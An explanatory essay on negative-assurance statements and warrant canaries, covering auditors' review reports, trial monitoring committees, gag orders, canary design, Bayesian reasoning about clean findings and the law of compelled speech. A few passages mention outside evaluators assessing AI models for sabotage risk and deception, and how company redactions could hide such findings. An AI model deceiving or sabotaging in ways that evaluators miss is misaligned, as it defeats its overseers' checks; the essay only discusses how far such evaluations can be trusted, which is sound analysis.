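# Negative-assurance statements and warrant canaries from bodies bound to secrecy

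## What is a negative-assurance statement, and why do bodies bound to secrecy make them?

A negative-assurance statement is a declaration that its maker found no problem of a stated kind in material the audience has not seen. The phrase comes from accounting, but similar statements come from internet companies that may have received secret government orders, committees that monitor clinical trials, official overseers of secret work, and, more recently, outside evaluators of AI companies.

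Three examples from 2026 show some of the range. Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026) declares that, as of 30 June, the data company had not received any national security letters, which are demands for customer records that the FBI can order the recipient to keep secret. In DHL Group's *Review report* (2026), dated 4 August, the accounting firm Deloitte writes of the logistics group's half-year accounts that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the accounting rules. OncLive's *IDMC Recommends Continuation of Phase 2 MRD Study of IMNN-001* (2026) reports that the committee monitoring a mid-stage trial of an ovarian cancer treatment recommended in September that the trial continue without modification. Such a committee's report can be a single line, like the model in FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US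 drug regulator: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed."

In each of these cases, a speaker with access to a secret tells an audience without access that something is absent. Deloitte, as auditor, sees the company's confidential books and tells an audience of mostly investors that it noticed no material error. Sayari differs in one respect, because it reports on itself. It is in the best position to know what letters it has received, but no outsider has checked its answer.

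Bodies bound to secrecy make these statements mainly because an absence is the one thing they can report about secret material without revealing it. Deloitte cannot publish its client's ledgers, and a trial committee that published its interim results would spoil the trial. Customers, investors and patients still have to make decisions, and one sentence from someone who has seen the material is better than nothing. Sometimes the audience also needs the statement for its own protection. PCAOB's *Letters for Underwriters and Certain Other Requesting Parties*, an archived US auditing standard, explains that underwriters (the banks that sell a company's new securities) can be liable for errors in the sale documents unless they made a reasonable investigation. They ask accountants for "comfort letters" partly to document that investigation.

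A clean statement is any statement that a body found, received or knows of no problem of a stated kind. All three examples are clean statements. Negative assurance is narrower. PCAOB's *AS 6101*, the current version of the US standard, defines it as a statement by accountants that, after they performed specified procedures, nothing came to their attention to make them believe that specified matters fall short of a specified standard. Accountants also call this limited assurance and contrast it with reasonable assurance, an auditor's positive opinion that something is correct, which rests on fuller testing.

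A negative-assurance statement covers only the kind of event it names. Riseup, a collective that runs email and other online services, once declared that it had received no national security letters and no orders from the US foreign intelligence court. Its *Canary Statement* now leaves out secret orders and covers only events that could compromise its users' security, such as a data breach or the loss of encryption keys. Users can therefore no longer take a renewal to mean that Riseup has received no secret orders.

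### Four claims that readers confuse

Few clean statements mean that there is no problem, although people tend to read them that way when they come from a trusted body. Very similar wording can express at least four different claims.

"There is no problem" is a claim about the world, and a speaker can safely make it only if it could hardly have missed a problem. A company will normally know whether the FBI has served it with a letter, so Sayari's first line comes close to a safe claim of this kind, although Sayari puts "to the best of our knowledge" in front of all ten of its declarations. Riseup makes a bolder claim when it says without qualification that nobody has compromised its systems. A skilled intruder leaves few traces, so even a sincere statement is worth no more than a report that Riseup has noticed nothing.

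"We looked and found none" is a claim about a search, and its value as evidence depends on the search's detection power, the chance that it would find a problem of the stated kind if there were one. Finding nothing is good evidence of absence when detection power is high, but when it is low the statement is nearly useless, even if true. The archived PCAOB standard acknowledges that accountants who give negative assurance unavoidably risk vouching for the absence of conditions that later prove to have existed.

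Auditors routinely say in their review reports that a review is less thorough than an audit. Deloitte notes that its work on the DHL Group accounts consisted mainly of questions to staff and analytical procedures (roughly, checking whether the figures look plausible against each other and against expectations), and so gives less assurance than an audit. PwC is more direct in its *Report on the review of consolidated interim financial statements* (2026), on the Swiss company Bellevue Group, warning that a review gives it no assurance of learning about every significant matter that an audit might find.

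In accounting, the wording of a conclusion indicates how much work the practitioner did. According to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a practitioner who has done fuller work concludes positively that "in our opinion" the client's claim "is reasonably stated". A practitioner who has run fewer tests, or tested smaller samples, concludes only that nothing came to light to indicate that the claim "is materially misstated". Even the positive form is not absolute assurance, since some risk of a wrong conclusion always remains. Outside accounting, the wording is a much poorer guide to effort. An evaluator of an AI model who writes "we found no evidence of deception" might have spent an afternoon or six months on the question, and the reader has to look elsewhere in the report to find out.

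When a body says "We may not say", it is describing what it is permitted to disclose, which, taken at face value, leaves open whether there is a problem. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, reported receiving "0-249" national security demands in the second half of 2025. A user of the service's forum asked about the entry in a post titled *ISRG may have received a National Security Letter or FISA Court Order?*, unsure whether it was a cause for concern. The uncertainty is reasonable, because US rules let companies report such demands in bands of 250, and the lowest band includes zero. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argues, however, that a company with no orders has no duty to use the government's formula, so using a band implies at least one order.

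Some official bodies go further and use a fixed reply, which they issue in the same words whatever they found. Its purpose is to reveal nothing about their findings, so a reader who is reassured by it has misread it.

None of the four phrases describes suppression, in which a body finds a problem but someone keeps it out of the public statement through a veto, pressure or the deletion of text. From the outside, a suppressed finding can look exactly the same as a search that found nothing.

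### Where the secrecy comes from

Speakers keep quiet mainly because law, contract or scientific protocol requires it, and the reason affects how much a reader should hold the silence against them.

Legal secrecy is the strictest kind. A gag order is a legal order that forbids its recipient to disclose that it exists. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* likens national security letters to administrative subpoenas. They are written commands, mostly from the FBI, for transaction records held by communications providers, financial institutions and credit agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the gag on a communications provider takes effect when a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may cause certain harms, among them danger to national security or interference with an investigation.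 It also binds the provider's officers, employees and agents. The gag protects the government's investigation, and the company cannot lift it on its own but can ask a court to review it. An employee who knowingly breaks the gag to obstruct the investigation commits a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

In response to this kind of secrecy, a company may publish a warrant canary, a regularly renewed statement that it has received no secret order. The company removes the statement or lets it lapse once it would be false.

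Contractual secrecy covers whatever the parties agreed to protect, usually commercial secrets, customer data or security details. The party that owns the secret can waive the restriction at any time. An outsider who breaks the agreement faces a lawsuit rather than prison, and will probably not get access again, which may be the heavier penalty for a body that depends on access. Auditors and the evaluators to whom AI companies give access work under such terms, and auditors must also follow professional rules.

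Contractual secrecy usually works through redaction, the removal of passages from a document before publication. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it cut some passages but let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the uncut version. METR (2026) reviewed both the argument and the cuts, including how extensive the cuts were and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's own text was subject to redaction in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. That report opens with a redaction summary, an evaluator's public statement of whether anyone removed text and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company's redactions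 removed further information important to the conclusions.

Scientific secrecy is unusual in that it exists to prevent bias rather than embarrassment. A data monitoring committee is the independent group that reviews a clinical trial's interim results by treatment arm and advises whether to continue. It is often the only group that sees those results, and the sponsor, the company or agency that runs the trial and appoints the committee, generally does not. FDA's reason is that people who know which arm is ahead may change how they conduct the trial or analyse the data, which would bias the result. FDA treats results as unblinded even when the arms are labelled only "A" and "B".

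This secrecy protects the trial's answer, and through it the future patients who will depend on that answer. Nobody can lift it early without some harm to the trial. If the committee wants a change, it should give the sponsor only the minimum data needed for a decision. A member who leaks may also break a written agreement, because FDA suggests that sponsors put confidentiality terms in writing before the trial begins, but the leak mainly harms the trial. The secrecy is no longer needed once the trial is over.

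These differences affect what a reader can fairly ask. An AI company that holds an evaluator to a confidentiality agreement chose to do so and could release more at any time, so it is fair to ask why it has not. A company under a gag order did not choose its silence, and withholding information is part of a trial committee doing its job properly.

### Renewals, one-off conclusions and recommendations

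Clean statements also differ in how long they stay current. The speaker renews a standing statement on a schedule, so a missed renewal may be a sign that the statement is no longer true. Sayari reissues its canary every quarter, and each version is valid for 90 days, so the notice of 30 June expired on 28 September. Riseup digitally signs its canary on four fixed dates a year and links to a recent news article to show that it did not prepare the text long in advance.

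A one-off conclusion has no scheduled update, so readers can't treat a missing update as a warning. Deloitte signed its review of the DHL Group accounts on 4 August, but the accounts end on 30 June, so someone who reads the review in November learns nothing from it about the autumn. In a comfort letter, the PCAOB standard requires accountants to make this limit explicit by naming a cutoff date, perhaps five days before the date of the letter, and saying that their procedures did not cover the days in between.

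A trial committee's "continue" is a recommendation rather than a statement about the evidence, so the reader has to infer the state of the evidence from it. The sponsor and the committee agree beforehand on criteria for stopping early. A recommendation to continue implies that the results met none of them, or at least that the committee saw no good reason to stop. The treatment may be working well or hardly at all. FDA describes "continue as designed" as the most frequent recommendation after an interim review.

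Any of these bodies can issue its statement as an attestation, which is a signed, dated statement by a named body that a stated claim holds within a stated scope. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, sets stricter preconditions, requiring a review and a decision that specified requirements have been shown to be met. According to the entry, the resulting assurance carries no legal guarantee of its own. Sayari uses the verb "attest" in its canary, but for its own conduct, whereas an auditor attests to somebody else's.

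A body that cannot give the clean version in full may still be able to give a qualified statement, which states its conclusion with a named exception or limit. METR's redaction summary is qualified because it contains an "except where" clause. As the last column below shows, some speakers cannot give a qualified statement when the news is bad.

| Speaker | Secret | Claim in the good case | What happens in the bad case |
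|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a warrant canary, such as Sayari | Government orders it has received | We have received none | It removes the claim or lets the notice lapse |
| Auditor reviewing half-year accounts, such as Deloitte | The client's books | Nothing has come to our attention | It changes its conclusion and describes the problem |
| Data monitoring committee | Interim results by treatment arm | Continue as designed | It advises the sponsor to modify, suspend or stop the trial |
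| Outside evaluator of an AI company, such as METR | The company's internal evidence | No redaction mattered to our conclusions | It names the exception, unless the company can prevent that |

When the news is bad, only the auditor's reader can normally expect an explanation. A canary's reader sees only that a sentence is missing. In a clinical trial, the committee advises the sponsor, who makes the final decision on whether to stop, so the public may hear of a warning only after the sponsor has decided how to respond.

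## How much should "we found nothing wrong" change a reader's mind?

A clean statement is informative only to the extent that its maker would have withheld it if there had been a problem. If an auditor would have signed the same statement about a fraudulent company, investors learn nothing from the signature, even if the statement is true.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this condition into numbers. It needs four of them here:

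- p is the chance, before the reader sees the statement, that there is a problem of the stated kind.
- d is the review's detection power.
- s is the chance of suppression once the reviewer has found a problem, so that the clean statement comes out anyway.
- f is the chance that the reviewer withholds the clean statement although nothing is wrong, perhaps because of a false alarm or a missed deadline.

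Suppose that reviewers examine 1,000 companies and that p is 10%, so 100 of the companies have a problem. With a detection power of 80% and no suppression, the reviewers find and report 80 of the problems and miss the other 20, so those 20 companies get clean statements. If f is 5%, 855 of the 900 sound companies also get clean statements. Of the 875 clean statements, 20 are wrong, or 2.3%. A reader who initially put the chance of a problem at 10% should therefore lower it to 2.3% after seeing a clean statement.

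Other values work the same way. A company with a problem gets a clean statement unless the reviewer both finds the problem and reports it, which happens with probability d(1 − s). So the general formula is:

P(problem given clean statement) = p[1 − d(1 − s)] / ( p[1 − d(1 − s)] + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

The formula ignores the small chance that a reviewer misses the real problem but withholds the statement because of a false alarm about something else. In the table, p is always 10% and f is 5%, except for the fixed reply, where f is zero because everyone gets the same sentence.

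| Review | d | s | Clean statements per 100 companies with a problem | Chance of a problem after a clean statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, nothing suppressed | 80% | 0% | 20 | 2.3% |
| Light, nothing suppressed | 30% | 0% | 70 | 7.6% |
| Thorough, half of findings suppressed | 80% | 50% | 60 | 6.6% |
| Fixed reply | any | 100% | 100 | 10% |

Suppression makes a clean report much less informative. A thorough review that loses half its findings is only slightly more informative than a light one that loses none, and exactly as informative as an honest review with a detection power of 40%. Only the product d(1 − s), the probability that a review finds a problem and reports it, matters to the reader. Accounting researchers have long treated audit quality this way. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the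 joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This is one of the two most common definitions.

Veterinary epidemiologists use the same formula, without the terms for suppression and false alarms, to work out how confident a country can be that its herds are free of a disease. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* applies it to Danish dairy cattle.

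### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A statement that nothing wrong was found can reassure readers, contrary to the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the saying in 2002 about UN inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong. If bear tracks in the snow are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then looking for tracks and finding none must lower the probability that a bear came. This follows from the rules of probability for any starting probability other than zero or one.

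Stephens describes two situations in which the inference fails. In the first, nobody looked for tracks (d is zero). In the second, the observer shares the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks (s is 100%). In both, seeing no tracks is equally likely with or without a bear, so the reader should stay at the starting probability.

Because of false alarms, a clean statement is reassuring only when d(1 − s) is larger than f. If d(1 − s) is smaller, unsound companies get clean statements more often than sound ones do, so a clean statement is a slightly bad sign.

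Stephens says that the argument gives the direction of the change, not its size. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, regard the textbook examples of "arguing from ignorance" as weak rather than unsound. Most disappointing clean statements are weak in the same way. A reader whose estimate moves from 10% to 7.6% has learned something, but seldom enough to change a decision.

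Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts only where finding evidence is highly expected. Geologists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they routinely argue from missing evidence. According to Brewer, these arguments are useful because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This is a good objection to a strict threshold, but the formula above has no threshold. The evidence weakens as detection power falls and disappears only when detection power is zero. Brewer's account still fits one sensible use of a weak clean statement, as a prompt to ask whether the reviewer could have seen the problem at all.

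### Scope, date and wording

Readers usually worry about more than the statement covers. Suppose a review has a detection power of 80% but looks at only a quarter of the places where a problem might be. For a reader who cares about all of them, the effective detection power is 20%, and a clean statement lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to only 8.6%.

Scope also includes how small a problem can be and still count. In Australia, doctors are supposed to report every child with sudden limp paralysis so that a laboratory can test for polio. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated how likely this system was to detect polio if it were present. At one infection per 100,000 people, or about 200 in the whole country, the chance was 8.2% in any month. Five years without a case would then raise the probability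 that Australia was free of polio from 50% to 96.9%. At one infection per million, or about 20 people, the same five years would raise it only to 56.5%.

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists four things to settle before claiming that a population is free of a disease: what counts as a case, which population, which period, and how common the disease would have to be for the claim to be false. Few "we found nothing wrong" statements in this field settle all four. The last is most often missing, although auditors partly address it with the word "material".

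An old statement loses value because new problems can arise after it. If the chance of a new problem is 1% a month, the reader whose doubt fell to 2.3% after a thorough review is back to nearly 10% after eight months. Renewing the statement helps, but only up to a limit. In the Australian model, confidence levels off at about 97% or 98%, even after 20 clean years, because travellers can bring in the virus at any time. The remaining doubt is roughly the monthly chance of a new importation divided by the monthly detection power, which is 0.28% over 8.4%, or about 3%. Once confidence has levelled off, a body that issues a standing statement can lower its readers' doubt further by looking harder, but not by repeating the statement for longer.

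Ambiguous wording forces the reader to average over what the words might mean. Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator's "we found no evidence of deception" is equally likely to describe a review with 80% detection power or a quick look with 10%. The average is 45%, which leaves the reader with a 6.0% probability of deception. Vague wording can do more harm than this, because a phrase like "no significant concerns" may remain defensible after the reviewer has found something serious. It then works much like suppression, without anybody having to lie.

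### Ten clean statements from one method

A long run of clean statements, which tends to impress readers, should count for less the more the reviews share blind spots.

Ten independent reviews can together be strong evidence, even if each is light. If each has a 30% chance of detecting a real problem, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or under 3%. Ten clean statements then lower the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 10% to about 0.5%, much lower than one thorough review would. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies this principle to whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a parasitic tapeworm. Its model pools negative results from independent surveillance programmes, covering up to five animal populations, into a single detection figure.

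If all ten reviews instead use one method that always catches the same 30% of possible problems and always misses the rest, the first clean statement brings the reader's estimate to 7.6%. The other nine change nothing, because they will miss any problem that the first review missed. Real methods probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A method that cannot detect half of all problems and catches 60% of the rest also catches 30% on average, but repeating it will never bring the reader's estimate below about 5.5%. All ten reviews can also be subject to the same suppression, if one contract gives one company final approval of every report.

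### Why informing the public also informs the adversary

A public statement reaches everybody, including the person the body is supposed to keep the secret from. When a customer learns from a warrant canary that no secret order has arrived, any criminal using the same service learns it too. Better wording can't prevent this, because the statement reassures only because the body would have withheld it if something were wrong, and withholding it would reveal the secret.

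In information theory, a yes-or-no statement reveals at most one bit on average. It reveals the full bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when the reader already expects one of them. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) illustrates this with a password check. If the password is a random string of 64 bits, the reply to a single guess reveals only a few billionths of a billionth of a bit on average, because it is almost sure to be "wrong".

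At p = 10%, a reader can learn at most 0.47 bit on average from whether a clean statement appears, and only a perfect review reaches that limit. With such a review, the statement appears nine times in ten and provides only 0.15 bit, because good news was already likely. The reader learns 3.3 bits the one time in ten that the statement's absence reveals a problem. Imperfect reviews provide much less on average, about 0.21 bit for the thorough review in the table and about 0.06 bit once half of its findings are suppressed.

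These small averages may not comfort whoever is guarding the secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) warns that an average suits a channel used many times, not an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs. When a suspect sees a canary disappear, the investigator loses 3.3 bits, not the average of 0.47. The limit also depends on what the adversary already believes. A suspect who thinks there is a 50% chance that the police are watching can get up to a full bit from a canary that gives an ordinary customer less than half a bit. A quarterly statement can also reveal roughly when the order came.

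Researchers on nuclear disarmament have worked on a version of this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, while the country that owns it wants to keep the design secret. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires the procedure to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. The first two requirements correspond to a low f and a high d. One common proposal is an "information barrier", which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as an electronic or software layer that hides raw measurements and shows the inspector only pass or fail. Even this can leak secrets, because the list of properties a real warhead must have may itself be sensitive.

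The technical work is fairly advanced. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) demonstrates an analog electronic barrier that passed a genuine test object of enriched uranium and rejected a depleted-uranium fake with high confidence. But it notes that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another state.

In the warhead case, the owner is willing to let the inspector learn the one-bit answer because the secret is the design behind it. Under a gag order, the answer itself is secret, and this difference matters more than the number of bits. A body protecting a mass of detail, such as a client's ledgers or a company's security arrangements, can usually say yes or no without giving that detail away. If the secret is the yes or no itself, the body must inform either everyone or no one, and a fixed reply informs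 no one.

### What if nobody knows the numbers?

Most of the figures above are made up, and in practice nobody knows the exact values of p, d or s for a given review. But readers can often use the formula with bounds instead of exact values, and a body can help them find those bounds by publishing its method, what it had access to and the terms on which it may publish.

A clean statement is equally strong evidence for readers who disagree about p, because it multiplies the odds of a problem by [1 − d(1 − s)] / (1 − f), which does not depend on p. For the thorough review, this factor is 0.21. A trusting reader who starts at a 10% probability of a problem ends at 2.3%, and a suspicious one who starts at 50% ends at about 17%.

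Outsiders can use a published method to estimate d step by step. The Australian laboratory test for polio detects about 97% of infections in adequate samples, but at most about 2% of infections cause paralysis, and doctors collected adequate samples from only 29% of the reported cases. Because each of these steps was on record, Watkins and colleagues could calculate that d was 8.2% a month. They could also calculate that it would have been 23.8% if every state had met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and sampling.

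Estimates of this kind are hard to disprove when they rest on expert opinion. Meletis and colleagues point out that if experts claim a detection power below 100%, a missed outbreak cannot refute the claim, because some misses are expected. It is better to check the reviewers against something independent.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) found a way to do this for company fraud. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors scrutinized its former clients intensely. The study compared how much older fraud came to light at these companies and at other firms' clients. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than the rest, which earlier research supports, the difference shows how much fraud normal scrutiny misses. The study's best estimate is that normal scrutiny catches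 about a third of frauds. This is an upper bound, because even the extra scrutiny will have missed some. The study also estimates that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, though it counts alleged frauds that ended in settlements. With these two figures, the formula lowers the probability of fraud at a company from 10% to about 7% when nobody has found any.

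Suppression is harder to observe, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to measuring it. Industrial plants there hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent agencies to repeat the measurements, usually within a few weeks. Under the normal system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For a random half of the 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, rechecked some readings without notice and, in the second year, linked pay to accuracy. False passes fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

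The study's figures allow a rough calculation of how informative a pass was, assuming auditors never failed a reading that was truly within the limit. Under the old terms, a pass lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit only from about 44% to about 34%. Under the new terms, it lowered the chance from about 38% to about 8%. The experiment can't fully separate s from d, because some auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost and probably never took them, but the distinction makes no difference to someone who relies on the pass.

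Few bodies bound to secrecy will undergo an experiment like this, so readers usually have to infer s from the publication terms. If the reviewed company can veto the text and nobody may mention the veto, s could be anything up to 100%. The range is much narrower if the reviewer can at least disclose that someone made cuts, as METR does in its redaction summaries.

Even loose bounds can be useful. Suppose a reader concludes from the published details that d is between 50% and 80%, s is at most 25%, and f is about 5%. A clean statement then cuts the odds of a problem by at least a third and at most about four-fifths. If the reader can only place p between 5% and 20%, the final probability could be from 1% to 14%. A reader who must be sure that the risk is below 5% would need a better review.

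## How does a warrant canary work, and is it lawful?

A gag order binds a company only once the company receives it. Until then, according to EFF, no US law stops the company from telling its customers that it has not received one. A company with a warrant canary publishes that statement while it is true and stops once an order arrives. No publicly known US ruling settles whether stopping counts as silence or as disclosure by other means.

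### From a mailing list to Apple

Most accounts credit the idea to Steven Schear, who proposed it in 2002 on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. Sophos News (2019) places the proposal shortly after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which widened the government's power to demand customer data in secret. Schear mainly wanted customers of internet providers to be able to learn that they were targets.

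Members of the same list had argued over a very similar scheme seven years earlier, and lawyers are still having much the same argument. In December 1995 Jim Bell suggested that a phone company could certify to a customer that no wiretap existed, and promise to withdraw the certificate as soon as that stopped being true. The lawyer Brian Davis objected in *Re: "Got a subpoena?"* (Davis, 1995), quoting the federal wiretap statute, which forbids providers to disclose the existence of an interception. Bell (1995) replied that a company could still keep to the letter of the law by telling the customer that it normally gives an assurance about wiretaps but "can no longer give you that assurance" for the last two weeks of January.

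The librarian Jessamyn West brought the idea to a wider public with a set of printable signs, which Boing Boing (2002) reported on 17 December. The best-known sign told library users that the FBI had not been there and asked them to watch closely for the sign's removal. West called the signs "technically legal" on the assumption, reproduced in Scoop's *US Librarians Strike Back*, that "it's only illegal to say they've been there if it's true".

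In *The FBI, and whether they've been here or not*, West later denied inventing the idea. A reader commented there that such signs could lull people into a false sense of security. The reader's library got its catalogue software and email through a county consortium, which had outsourced the work to suppliers including Google. The FBI could serve a letter on any of them without the library hearing of it. West did not disagree. The same problem affects any company that keeps customer data on somebody else's servers, because its canary would almost always reveal an order addressed to the company but almost never one addressed to a supplier.

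The storage company rsync.net began publishing a canary in 2006, probably the first business to do so. EFF's 2014 list of canaries quotes the original version, a flat denial that the company had ever received a warrant. By 9 November 2026, rsync.net's weekly message instead listed all warrants and subpoenas since 2006 under four locations (Silicon Valley, Denver, Zurich and Hong Kong), with "(none)" entered for each. This seems a better design. If a warrant arrived without a gag, the company could add it to the list and keep publishing the canary. With the original version, it would have to remove the denial, and customers could not tell a routine search from a secret one.

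In June 2013, the FBI's general counsel refused to let Apple publish the total number of national security requests it had received, according to the company's brief to the US foreign intelligence court (Apple 2013). That November, Apple included a warrant canary near the end of a report on government requests: "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act." The government was then using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Daring Fireball's *Apple* (2013), a blog post published the same day as the report, explained that if the sentence were missing from a later report, readers could assume Apple had received such an order.

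### A canary in force in 2026

Qubes OS is an operating system built for security, and its developers publish one of the most carefully made canaries. *Qubes canaries* lists 47 from January 2015 to June 2026, usually about three months apart. The next in the series, *Qubes Canary 048* (2026), has these main parts.

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The team has never received a warrant concerning the Qubes OS project | Names the absent event |
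| Date of issue | 9 September 2026 | Fixes the last day that the claim covers |
| Renewal date | The first fourteen days of December 2026 | Tells readers when silence begins to count |
| Signatures | Two members of the security team, each with a cryptographic key | Makes forgery by outsiders very difficult |
| Proof of freshness | Fifteen news headlines and the identifier of a recent Bitcoin block | Shows that the team did not prepare the text earlier |

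Read strictly, the claim about "warrants" does not cover national security letters, which are administrative demands. The team's examples, an order to hand over its signing keys or to build in a backdoor, suggest that the team means something broader, but a reader cannot be sure. Sayari's statement is more precise, and one of its ten lines covers any gag that stops Sayari from telling customers about a government demand for their data.

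A catch-all line like Sayari's is useful because gag orders can also accompany demands unrelated to national security. In 2016 Open Whisper Systems, the company behind the messaging app Signal, received a grand jury subpoena for account information linked to two phone numbers. According to the ACLU, a US civil-liberties group, a magistrate judge had signed an accompanying yearlong gag order. A canary that mentioned only national security letters and foreign intelligence orders could have stayed up throughout and still been true.

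Because its canary uses the word "ever", the Qubes team could never truthfully repeat the claim after a single warrant, so the canary can give only one warning. First Look Media, a news publisher, avoided this problem in 2015 by having each monthly canary cover only the previous month. A publisher can resume this kind of canary after a month without orders, but doing so also reveals roughly when the orders stopped.

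The proof of freshness shows that a canary was not signed far in advance. Without it, the team could sign several years of canaries in one sitting, and anyone who later took control of the website could release them on schedule. Nobody can predict the identifier of a future Bitcoin block, so the signers must have finished a canary containing a block's identifier after that block appeared. This establishes only the earliest possible date of signing; the latest is the publication date, which readers have to observe for themselves.

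A valid signature shows that somebody used the right key, but not that they were free to refuse. The Qubes team warns that force, blackmail or a compromised laptop could produce a false canary. Having two signers helps if one receives a secret order and cannot tell the other. The second might keep signing in good faith, but the first signer's signature would be missing. In 2014 SpiderOak, a storage company, required signatures from three people in different places, so that a government would need the help of all three to produce a false canary.

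Readers also have to wait to learn of a warrant. One that reached the Qubes team on 10 September would not show until the renewal window closed on 14 December, 95 days later. With rsync.net the wait would be about a week. A shorter wait warns customers sooner but gives the company less time to go to court before the next canary is due, so EFF suggests leaving at least a few months between the period a canary covers and its publication.

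Most readers will never check any of this, and attempts to automate the checking have made little progress. First Look released AutoCanary, free software for creating and managing canaries, and Sophos News reported in 2019 on a proposed standard to make canaries easier to use. NLnet's *Canarytail* reports that a later standardisation project won a grant starting in December 2021 but did not take place as planned.

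### Lapsing by default or taking down the sign

Who has to act, and when, may matter in court. A library sign is undated and stays up by default, so to warn users, a librarian who had received a gagged letter would have to deliberately take it down after the gag took effect. The Qubes canary is dated, so the September text stays true even if a warrant arrives in October, and the signers can send the signal by doing nothing. First Look also planned not to renew its canary if it received a secret order, according to The Intercept (2015), one of its publications.

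The government could keep an undated sign in place just by forbidding the librarian to touch it, which looks much like an ordinary gag order. To keep the Qubes canary current, it would have to make two people write, date and sign a new statement that they know to be false. A canary that lapses by default is therefore safer in law, if canaries are safe at all. But it can also cause false alarms, because a team that forgets its deadline sends the same signal as one under a gag order.

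Many corporate canaries fall somewhere in between. Apple's sentence appeared in a periodic report, so someone had to decide whether to repeat it in the next one. Sayari's notice expires on its own, but the company also warns that removing or rewording any single line may be a signal. A company that drops one line and renews the rest shows readers what kind of demand to suspect, but it will also find it harder to argue that it merely stayed silent.

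Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, expected companies to go further and build the signal into the product. A storage service might include a tripwire that alerts users whenever anyone opens their files. A user could hire a tester to request the data regularly, and if the company disabled the tripwire to comply with a secret order, the tester would notice. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid the design before any secret order existed.

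### The argument that the government cannot compel a lie

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. EFF cites a court case that New Hampshire lost over requiring drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. EFF accepts that a gag order may be able to compel silence, but argues that the government should not have the power to compel a lie by ordering someone to keep publishing a canary that has become false.

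Courts sometimes uphold compelled statements, mostly in commerce. They have upheld cigarette warnings in some cases and rejected them in others. EFF notes that courts have tended to require, at a minimum, that compelled statements be true. When it helped launch Canary Watch, a site for tracking canaries, EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech, but it acknowledged that no court had yet addressed canaries. In 2015, The Intercept likewise found no public record of a court test.

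Wexler argues that a compelled false canary should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the government to show that a measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government already lets companies report secret demands in broad numerical bands, so it has a less restrictive alternative to forcing a lie. It could answer that even a band would reveal the change from no orders to at least one, which may be what it wants to hide. Wexler grants this but thinks the government would still find a compelled canary harder to defend than a gag.

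Canaries also weaken one of the government's defences of the gags themselves. The government has argued that a gag on a national security letter suppresses no existing wish to speak and covers only information that the recipient learned from the government. But a company that has published a canary for years was speaking on the subject before any letter came. The government has also maintained that very few recipients want to speak. This claim matters in practice because the FBI issued more than 15,000 letters seeking information on US persons in 2012, and the government has estimated that it could not function if it had to review a large share of them.

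Some of the law has become less favorable to canaries since Wexler wrote. In 2014, courts might still have applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to compelled lies but a weaker test to gags, which would have given companies with canaries an advantage. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to the gag on national security letters and upheld it anyway. By then Congress had also amended the statute so that a recipient who objects to a gag can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to approve it. If the government can meet strict scrutiny for a gag, it may also meet it for an order to maintain a false canary, although a judge could still find a forced lie more offensive than forced silence.

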